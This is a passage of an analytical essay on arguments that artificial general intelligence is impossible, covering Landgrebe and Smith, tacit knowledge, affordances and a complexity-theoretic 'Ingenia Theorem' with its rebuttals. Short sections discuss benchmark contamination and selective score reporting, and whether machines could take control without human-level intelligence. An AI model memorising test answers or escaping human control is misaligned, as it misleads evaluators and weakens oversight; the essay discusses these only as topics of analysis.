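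It is also physically impossible to copy a brain exactly by measuring it, because quantum physics prevents anyone from measuring the complete state of a single brain. But AGI requires much less than an exact copy, even on Landgrebe and Smith's own definition. Less exact models might be enough, and the obstacle to building them seems to be missing knowledge. That obstacle could last for centuries, or a discovery could remove it, and neither the 2026 paper nor the earlier book gives a way to tell which will happen.

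### Whether an imperfect model would be enough

Rapaport also questions whether a machine needs a model of the whole human system. He distinguishes simulating someone's behaviour, which means getting the same results, from emulating it, which means getting them in the same way. A program that adds a column of figures simulates a clerk without copying anything in her brain. If the brain's complexity is an obstacle only to emulation, simulation may still succeed.

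Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, and that no such proof is possible in traffic. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have that reliability either. Self-driving cars might have new kinds of accidents and still be an improvement if they had fewer serious accidents in total.

People also act on incomplete models of the world, and may have to. Rapaport, borrowing an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, notes that a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would never take off. The balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas and can ignore the atoms.

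Rapaport is less fair when he says that by an "adequate" model Landgrebe and Smith mean a perfect one. Simon quotes the book's definition, under which an approximate model is adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose. That rebuts the charge of perfectionism but creates another problem for the argument. If "adequate" means nearly exact, a machine may not need an adequate model. If it means good enough for the job, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no model could ever be good enough for each job people do. General facts about complexity can't establish that, since a model that can't predict a conversation may still be good enough to answer an email.

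The phrase "a model of the brain" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a model that predicts what a particular brain will do or one that behaves realistically without matching any particular brain. Simon compares the brain to a hurricane. Meteorologists can't predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane that hits other houses. In the same way, a program might be a good example of a human-level mind even if it never predicts what Simon himself would choose in a difficult case. He also compares such a program to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that made music even though it could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing.

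Engineers can also build things that they can't fully model. Rapaport observes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that nobody can analyse completely include steam engines and computers. Large language models are a closer example. Programmers set up a training process that adjusted billions of numbers until the program predicted text well, without writing down equations for English conversation. These models write fluent English, although nobody knows how to model even a roundworm's brain. Landgrebe and Smith classify them as partial models, which can get most syntax right without capturing human cognition as a whole. They may be right, but then it is harder to argue that useful language requires a model of the brain.

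In *What Is a Machine?* (2024), another contribution to the symposium, Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings object that the argument assumes AI is a model trained on data and run on a digital computer, when AI could conceivably be made in other ways. Engineers might grow nerve tissue, for example. If the tissue had the right kind of complexity, they wouldn't need to describe that complexity in equations, just as parents don't need equations to have a child. They would still have to learn how to make the tissue grow into something useful.

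### How people cope with a non-ergodic world

People also learn from a limited number of past experiences, and the world changes for them as much as for a machine. If a non-ergodic world made learning from the past useless, people would be helpless too.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to a non-ergodic process "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. This is partly true. A child who has never seen a kitchen fire may still have the sense to run out and shout for help. But she has had years of other preparation, and evolution prepared her brain before that. A doctor facing a new disease similarly relies on years of training, and often learns which treatments work by first trying some that don't.

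People's success is also easy to exaggerate. Simon says that we mostly "muddle through". For example, since we can't predict next month's weather, we pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men. People get by with rules of thumb rather than mastering complex systems, and a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Simon can't think of any human intellectual ability that computation clearly couldn't provide.

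The reply about preparation also undermines part of Landgrebe and Smith's own case. They hold that the brain copes with the world although nobody can model the world mathematically. If so, coping with the world doesn't require a mathematical model of it, and a machine might not need one either. They could say that a computer, unlike a brain, can do nothing without a model. But then their argument depends entirely on whether a computer can do what the brain does, and the disorder of the outside world matters little to it. People's ability to respond well to new situations shows only what the machine would have to achieve.

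### Benchmarks and memorised answers

Many people believe that AGI is coming because AI systems score higher on standard tests every few months. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these scores are unreliable, and their best example is a test of programming.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems that users reported in open-source software. A program proposes a repair, and the software's own tests check whether it works. By early 2026, the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that people had checked. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI announced that February that it would stop publishing its scores on this set. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests, for example, rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models could reproduce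 some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers had been in their training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Memorised solutions make programs look better than they are, but tests that reject correct repairs make them look worse. The flaws identified in the audit affect about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16 per cent. An honest programmer who failed all 82 could score at most about 84 per cent. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the programs can't write software.

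A harder test, SWE-bench Pro, uses some code that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it appeared in 2025, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking but acknowledge that the new problems were also deliberately longer and harder. Nobody knows how much of the gap came from memorised answers.

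Other tests have similar problems. In one experiment they cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden text. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. All this fits the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

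Landgrebe and Smith draw the reasonably modest conclusion that a flawed test weakens the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but does not show that they can never have it. They also accept that models have kept improving on tests designed to prevent memorisation, though by less. Memorisation can't explain every result, however. When a model proves something nobody had proved before, and a computer checks each step, there was no published proof for the model to remember.

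### Predictions about unfamiliar problems

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail if researchers keep supplying problems that were absent from training, because in their view machines cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. Almost any page-long email contains a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and language models answer such emails every day. The book also predicted, as Rapaport quotes it, that nobody could "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. In 2023 Rapaport thought that it arguably did respond this way, although he denied that it understood anything.

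Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of problems rather than new combinations of words. In support, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues, who tested "reasoning" models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that the models failed once the puzzles became long enough. This is odd evidence for an argument about complex systems, because the Tower of Hanoi is clearly a logic system, with three pegs, some discs and two or three fixed rules. Many people would also make mistakes writing out a thousand moves by hand.

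ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because it is meant to measure how well a system handles something unfamiliar. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored only 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction seemed right at that point. In July, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

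The foundation then published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different one. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by passing it each new screen and storing what has happened so far. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works from. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) emphasises that the difference between the scores was not an improvement over time.

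The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models, since the standard harness does not favour any company. But an employer would use the model and its software together, and the two together are still a machine. The 99.9 per cent is therefore relevant to whether a machine can solve these games, unless the extra features happen to suit this test and would be little help elsewhere. Goodhart's law gives some reason to suspect this, and developers can also train their models on similar games. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

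Even 62.7 per cent counts strongly against the prediction that machines will fail on whatever was absent from their training. Landgrebe and Smith could still point out that someone designed each game with fixed rules, so the games are logic systems, however unfamiliar they look. A shop or a hospital has no such rules, and its staff, customers and suppliers keep changing. A fairer test of their main claim would put a machine in charge of one for a year and compare it with a human manager. If machines kept failing at this while getting better at games, Landgrebe and Smith's view would become more plausible, but this wouldn't show that the failure had to continue.

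### Jobs and control if they are right

Landgrebe and Smith expect most human work to change. They distinguish AGI from narrow AI, which does particular tasks, and they think narrow AI will transform people's lives. Rapaport quotes their view that the real challenge is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised". In the 2026 paper, they say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. A company that accepted this might keep its best programmers as reviewers and employ fewer others, without any machine having general intelligence.

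The book's argument does not fully support its title, because machines might take control without matching human intelligence. Rapaport says that an AI could fail to understand a pun and still rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith say that machines cannot rule because they have no will, but people can lose control to something that has no will. Ragnar Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but still rejects their conclusion. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), he argues that we should also ask what technology does to us, and he warns of a "degeneration effect". If people stop practising a skill because a machine does it for them, they may eventually be unable to take the work back.

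Complexity could even make machines harder to control. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the book's arguments may be less relevant to whether people can build intelligent machines than to whether they can make them safe. People often build things they don't understand, but nobody can formally guarantee how a complex system will behave if it can't be modelled well enough to predict.

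## Unstated know-how and the agency of living things

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can describe the human mind in equations. Other critics of AI start from the more familiar fact that skilled people can't fully describe their own skills. An accountant may glance at a column of figures and sense that something is wrong before she can say what. Afterwards she might mention a suspiciously round number, but she couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner notice everything she does.

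### Know-how that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put this fact into a phrase in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." You can recognise one face among a thousand, for example, without being able to say how. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. The argument against machines has two premises:

1. People do much of their work using know-how that they can't state.
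2. A machine can do only what somebody has stated in its instructions.

If both are true, machines can't do that work.

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case of this kind, in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. Dreyfus thought they relied on four assumptions, and he rejected them all:

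- The brain works in on-or-off steps, like a digital computer.
- The mind works by applying rules to pieces of information.
- People can put all knowledge into formal rules.
- The world consists of separate facts that make sense independently of one another.

To understand what a chair is, you need to know how knees bend, why people get tired, what tables are for, and seemingly endless other facts.

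In the 1980s Douglas Lenat tried to make a long enough list of common-sense facts by starting Cyc, a database that people filled by hand. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a publisher's announcement of the computer scientist Peter Denning's book *Turing's Mistake*. Denning says that even this did not give expert systems, which are programs meant to reason like specialists, the common sense they needed. He concludes that much of what experts know can't be put into propositions. Cyc supports Dreyfus's doubts about rule-based AI, but it tested only one way of getting knowledge into a machine.

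The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why some jobs had resisted automation. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he argued that computers had taken over much bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work because people could write down the procedures. They had taken over much less of the work of managers, who need judgement and persuasion, or of cleaners, who have to see, move and adapt in untidy rooms. Managers are well paid and cleaners badly paid, so employment had grown at both ends of the pay scale and shrunk in the middle.

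Autor didn't think the paradox was a permanent barrier and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings, as Amazon did in warehouses where robots carry whole shelves across a clear floor to human packers. Or they can let a program learn from examples.

### Rules that people follow without knowing them

Polanyi also showed that people can follow a rule without knowing it. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed she needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

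The formula illustrates Turing's 1950 reply to the argument from the informality of behaviour, because the cyclist's steering follows a law even though she has no rule in mind.

Turing added that people could search for such laws and fail to find them even if they existed. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a new number. The program followed a complete set of rules, so failing to find them would not have shown that there were none.

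### Learning from examples

Machine learning makes the second premise false. Programmers build face-recognition programs by training a neural network on many labelled photographs until it produces the right names. Nobody explains what each face looks like or otherwise states the know-how at any stage, and the programmers usually can't work it out from the finished network.

The same method works for some physical skills, including walking, which most people couldn't explain how they do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, doubt that algorithms can achieve general intelligence, but they report that a four-legged robot can learn a fast, steady walk from the forces it measures at its feet.

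Denning accepts that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own, which humans won't understand. This fits badly with what he calls the representation problem. He says a computer can process only what somebody has encoded, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. But engineers can encode examples of people using their know-how, such as photographs, recordings and pages of text, without encoding the know-how itself.

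Denning answers that performance skills are different. A virtuoso violinist can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully, and he says we don't know how to encode what she does. Even a robot that could observe and imitate her would have no biological body, so it couldn't grasp how she or her audience felt.

Not knowing how to encode a skill is a gap in present knowledge. Violin pupils learn less from descriptions than by listening, copying and trying again while a teacher corrects them. A robot could learn in a similar way if it had good enough hands and enough practice, though both might be expensive. Denning could argue that a violinist needs her feelings to judge the sound, but then the robot would play audibly worse, and he gives no evidence that it would.

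He is more persuasive about context. Whether a remark is sarcastic or sincere depends on earlier conversations, which depended on still earlier ones. A company's written records leave out much of this history, so a program that has read all the records may still misjudge an angry client. But a new employee also arrives without that history and picks it up by working there.

Denning doesn't think the barrier will protect people. He argues that if machines can't read what humans leave unsaid, it may be impossible to align them reliably with human intentions. He expects networks of AI agents to cause severe problems without reaching human-level intelligence, and considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

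Dreyfus also had to respond to machines that learn. In a 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had a humanlike body. Some biologists have since made a similar argument about what living things can do.

### New uses for old objects

The biologists' argument uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Roli and colleagues argue as follows:

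1. A general intelligence must be able to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its makers have defined, at least implicitly, and with whatever follows from them.

They conclude that no algorithm can find truly new uses, so none can be a general intelligence.

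A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on. You can't deduce from its use as a paperweight that it would open a coconut. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can know all of an object's uses beforehand, though they don't claim that the number is infinite. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) maintain that set theory can't be applied to affordances, and therefore that no theory based on sets could deduce how life will evolve.

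The second premise is plausible, but finding a new use doesn't require a list of uses. Nobody could list all the useful sentences people will ever write, but people write new ones from a limited vocabulary. Similarly, a robot's motors accept a limited range of commands. Whatever the robot does with an engine block in the next hour will be some sequence of those commands, whether or not anybody has named the result. The robot can try different sequences and keep any that opens the coconut.

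Such a robot might bump into the engine block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but Roli and colleagues ask how it could tell that this matters and that moving the block to the left doesn't. If the task takes several steps and none of them shows that the robot is getting closer to its goal, they say, success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This is a serious difficulty for a robot that starts from nothing, but it makes success slow and unlikely, not impossible.

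Most robots wouldn't have to start from nothing. A robot that had already broken nuts on a rock would have a reason to try the engine block first. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022), a review of robotics, holds that insights about new uses must be computable from memories of earlier actions and perceptions. It proposes a design that would learn this way, which is weaker evidence than a working robot would be.

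Roli and colleagues would reply that such a use is not really new. They accept that a planning program could find the coconut trick if it already had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But a person who thinks of the trick presumably knows these things too. Either having these facts makes both discoveries too predictable to count as new, or both count because nobody had put the facts together before.

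They also say mathematical insight isn't algorithmic. Their example is Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. His description would fit a long search with occasional successes equally well.

Machines can even benefit from uses that nobody programmed. *Emergence of Organisms* (2020) describes hypothetical robots that sweep a floor that has bumps near the recharging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it reaches the sockets faster than the others. If engineers noticed and copied the dent, later robots would have it too.

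### Whether a computation can be "unprestatable"

Kauffman distinguishes unpredictable processes from "unprestatable" ones. A die roll is unpredictable, but you can list the six possible results beforehand. In an unprestatable process, you can't specify the possibilities in advance. In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) say that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, whereas the evolution of life and some human art are both.

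In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) examines this distinction mathematically. People usually describe a system by grouping its detailed states, such as all the arrangements of atoms that give a gas the same temperature. Palessandro asks whether someone could specify in advance every such description a system will ever need.

For a finite system that follows fixed, known rules, the answer is always yes. Two light switches, for example, have four possible combined states, and there are 15 ways to sort four states into groups, so anyone could list them all. Such a system also eventually repeats itself, so a long enough search would show which descriptions ever become relevant. The search might be impractically long, but there is no mathematical barrier to it.

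Palessandro constructs an infinite system in which all the possible variables are known from the start, and that carries out a universal computation as it changes. Determining whether a particular variable will ever become relevant is then equivalent to determining whether a particular program will ever halt, and no algorithm can do that for every variable.

This undermines the contrast between living things and computers, because a computation can also be unprestatable in this sense. Kauffman could reply that he means something stronger, that nobody could even name all the variables in the evolution of life beforehand. Palessandro finds that this can happen in an infinite system if every mathematically possible grouping counts as a description. But most of those groupings have no physical meaning, so the descriptions people need may still be possible to specify.

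### Machines without goals of their own

Roli and colleagues think algorithms have these limits because algorithms can't want anything. An organism makes and repairs its own parts and dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) lists this first among three fundamental differences between living and algorithmic systems. A neural network's designers choose its data and its measure of success, even if it finds patterns that nobody expected.

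A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* disputes the related claim that an AI agent's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter argues that a language model's gigabytes of trained numbers are such a history. That is true if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean an organisation that keeps rebuilding itself, which the trained numbers don't do.

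However, it's unclear why a worker's replacement would need goals of its own. An accountant's clients and employer set most of her goals at work, and they would probably prefer a machine that didn't choose different ones. Roli and colleagues themselves warn that a machine with its own goals might be impossible to control, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

They also consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a real agent from a sophisticated imitation, and admit that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more about living things, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to accept the account, but an employer who can't tell the imitation's work from a person's could still replace the person.

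Roli and colleagues apply their conclusion only to AI based on Turing machines, and suggest that engineers might get past the limit by building robots out of living cells. Such robots would still be artefacts, so the argument doesn't apply to every machine.

Even for digital computers, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Roli and colleagues say that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable. But a finite table could list everything an accountant should do during her career, so the claim can't be true of any limited period of work. They compare their result to Gödel's theorem, and note that true statements that number theory can't prove are rare in practice. They also say that no model will ever be complete, but that people can always extend one to include a behaviour it missed. Such extensions may be enough for an employer.

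### Deciding what is relevant

An accountant who is checking an invoice could consider the amount, the supplier, the date, the typeface, the weather that day or the number of vowels in the address. She ignores nearly all of this without thinking about it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability:

1. Before you can solve a problem by rules, you have to decide which features of the situation are relevant.
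2. If you made that decision by rules too, you would first have to decide what was relevant to *it*, and so on without end.
3. Living things do manage to decide what is relevant.

So, they conclude, living things must do it in some way that isn't algorithmic.

Relevance also depends on the organism, so no single list of relevant features would suit both a paramecium and a porpoise. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a paramecium, a single-celled creature, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise glides through it.

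The second premise is the weak one, because the regress can stop at a rule that nobody had to choose. A newborn baby looks for milk without first deciding that it is relevant, because evolution gave her the reflex. A program can likewise start with tendencies from its design or training, and use them without first working out why they are the right ones. Jaeger and colleagues would say that a program's starting point comes from outside it, whereas an organism's goals come from its need to stay alive. But babies don't choose their reflexes either, so this difference doesn't explain why only an organism could avoid the regress.

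Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion also allows for machines doing human jobs. They accept that algorithms can mimic the process, and deny only that algorithms can capture it "in its entirety". Whether a machine can do a job depends on how often the missing part causes mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without being told what mattered in them, though an office would be a harder test.

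### Whether machines can be entrepreneurs

Entrepreneurs are a good test of these arguments because much of their work is finding new uses for things and deciding what to aim for. In *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs* (2023), Van Den Hauwe argues that entrepreneurs need general intelligence, including tacit knowledge, a will and the ability to cope with extreme novelty. He uses Landgrebe and Smith's argument to conclude that no machine can have it, and calls this "an undeniable fact". His argument can't be stronger than theirs, and they now accept that it may be possible in principle to simulate a complex system.

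He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of searching for the best answer beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. So neither a program nor a human can be the best at everything. People do well because the problems they meet are not a random sample of all possible problems but have patterns, which a program can use too.

Whether an entrepreneur needs general intelligence depends on what "entrepreneur" means, and the economists Van Den Hauwe discusses disagree about the definition. Israel Kirzner describes entrepreneurs as people who are alert to opportunities. Trading programs already do a narrow version of this when they buy something in one market and sell it for more in another. Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein define an entrepreneur as an owner who risks capital on her own judgement. Lawmakers decide whether a machine may own capital, and a human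 owner could let a program make the judgements.

Van Den Hauwe prefers Jesús Huerta de Soto's view that entrepreneurs create profit out of nothing and so resemble God. It is hard to test whether a machine could do that. But the seller of a new kind of umbrella makes the same profit whether a person or a program had the idea, because the customer is paying for the umbrella.

Austrian economists, the school Van Den Hauwe draws on, also argue that a computer can't replace the market, because much of the knowledge needed to plan an economy arises only when people trade. This is a serious argument against a central planning computer, but not against a program that competes in the market, because the program would learn from prices and customers as human entrepreneurs do. It could try many small ventures and drop the ones that lost money, even if it couldn't explain why the others worked.

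Van Den Hauwe's remaining argument is that a machine without a will can't pursue any goals. But an owner could give the program the goal of making a legal profit, and it could choose products, suppliers and prices to reach it. The owner would still have to want the money and accept the risk of losing it, but she could do both for a hundred companies at once. The people who would otherwise have founded those companies would need other work.

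## The claim that learning human-like intelligence takes too much computation

Training a program on examples is in effect a search through an enormous number of possible programs for one that behaves well. Gil Kalai suggested that such a search might take exponential resources even if a good program exists. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove something close to this for programs that behave like people.

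They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that such a program is possible in principle. But they reject the inference that companies will soon build one. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

### How quickly the work grows

Suppose one method takes n² steps to deal with n items and another takes 2<sup>n</sup>. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, they would take this long:

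| Items (n) | n² steps | 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 millionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |

The first method's work grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The second method's work grows exponentially, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial method solves it.

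NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

A manager drawing up a rota may face an NP-hard problem called satisfiability. She has a list of yes-or-no choices, such as whether Ann works on Monday, and a list of conditions, such as "Ann works on Monday, or Bob works on Tuesday, or Carol is off on Friday". She has to find choices that meet every condition. The problem becomes easy if no condition involves more than two choices, a special case called 2-SAT. If the condition is "Ann works on Monday or Bob works on Tuesday" and Ann is off on Monday, then Bob must work on Tuesday, which may force a third choice. A program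 can follow these chains and quickly check whether they lead to a contradiction.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, probably no fast method solves every case of it, but a particular case may still be easy. For example, working out which of 300 unpaid invoices a payment covers is NP-hard in general, but it becomes difficult only when the amounts have dozens of digits, which doesn't happen with real invoices.

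### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They give her much better conditions than any real engineer has:

- She can keep collecting examples of what people do in different situations, and the examples contain no errors or bias.
- She can use any learning method free of charge, including methods nobody has invented yet.
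- A suitable program definitely exists, and it may be one that runs quickly.
- She needs only a modest chance of finding a program, and the program has to be only slightly better than guessing.

Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, so n measures how complicated situations can be. Dr Ingenia also has a limit, K, on the length of her program. Her problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit that satisfies

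Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and 10 of them are human-like in any given situation. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time.

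Van Rooij and colleagues chose this very low standard on purpose. They argue that if Dr Ingenia can't meet it in a reasonable time, real engineers, who have worse data and higher ambitions, can't succeed either.

### The proof

To prove that a problem is hard, mathematicians often show that a fast method for it would also solve another problem that they already know to be hard. They call this a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can collect as many samples as you like, each consisting of a string of n binary digits and a label, which is 0 or 1. You also know that one of two things is true:

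- An efficient program below a certain size predicts the label perfectly.
- No program below that size predicts the label noticeably better than a coin toss.

You have to tell from the data alone whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or every short program is useless. This is hard, even though the two cases are so different, because labels that come from a short hidden rule can look just like coin tosses. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is intractable.

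The reduction then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour". There are two possible behaviours, so a guess is right half the time.
3. Run her method on this data many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that is noticeably better than a coin toss. If no program beats a coin toss, none of hers will.
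5. The best score therefore reveals which of the two possibilities is true, so her method provides a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

The last step assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomized ones. This is unproved, but few computer scientists would object to the assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will almost certainly be a "decoy" that may look human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by dividing it up. If engineers could quickly build and combine separate models of language, memory and reasoning, they would have a fast method for the whole.

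### Data from people and data from anywhere

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in what amounts to the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof runs it on data from Perfect-vs-Chance. That data can follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently. Her method could work on human behaviour and fail on this data without contradiction.

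The paper's appendix avoids the gap by requiring her method to work "regardless of the distribution", meaning whatever pattern the data follows. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can then work, but AI-by-Learning is no longer specifically about people. It becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of those functions can't be learned.

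He points out that you could replace "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any of the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

Someone defending the theorem could reply that ImageNet is a single dataset of limited size, whereas intractability concerns how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. Guerzhoy gives a simpler example that avoids this objection. A program has to learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones, where a picture is dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

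Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of random characters. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij's paper treats it as significant that the proof covers only data that a computer can generate efficiently. He replies that this excludes too little. A computer can efficiently generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can learn to predict the result. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like that.

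Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-hard, when that problem might be a case of 2-SAT, which can be solved efficiently. For the same reason, he rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Her perfect data makes it easier, but having to learn from every possible kind of data may make it much harder.

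One could try to repair the proof by assuming that people can follow any algorithm, so that human behaviour includes functions nobody can learn from examples. For instance, a clerk might encipher messages with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict her output from the messages alone. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow any algorithm in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the training data might include their notes, which would make learning easier. Leaving the secret key out of the data would make learning impossible, but he finds that problem unnatural. The missing key would also be unlikely to prevent a machine from replacing the clerk, since her employer would give the machine the key too.

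### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a firm describes each invoice by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the supplier is new. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an unknown rule determines which need a second look. If the rule could be anything, a program that had seen the right answers for a million combinations could infer nothing about the other 48,576. But if the program assumes that only one of the 20 facts matters, five well-chosen examples are enough to identify it, because each can rule out about half of the remaining facts.

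Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. A program needs one to learn anything beyond its examples, though with the wrong one it will learn the wrong rule. The network that learned to classify ImageNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over a picture. It doesn't have to learn what an ear looks like separately for each place an ear might appear. This design suits photographs but would be useless for data from a hash function.

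In Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, a report on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Dr Ingenia can consider only neural networks, but this doesn't help much, because they can represent such a wide range of functions. She needs an assumption that fits how people behave, and the formal problem contains no information about that.

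Guerzhoy admits that nobody may ever discover the right assumptions for human-level AI, but as far as he knows, no one has proved that discovering them is mathematically impossible.

### Evolution and children

Evolution produced human-like minds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such minds are too hard to find. Van Rooij and colleagues don't explain how evolution did this. They mention the subject only in passing, in a list of things that formal models can help to test, which includes claims about what could have evolved.

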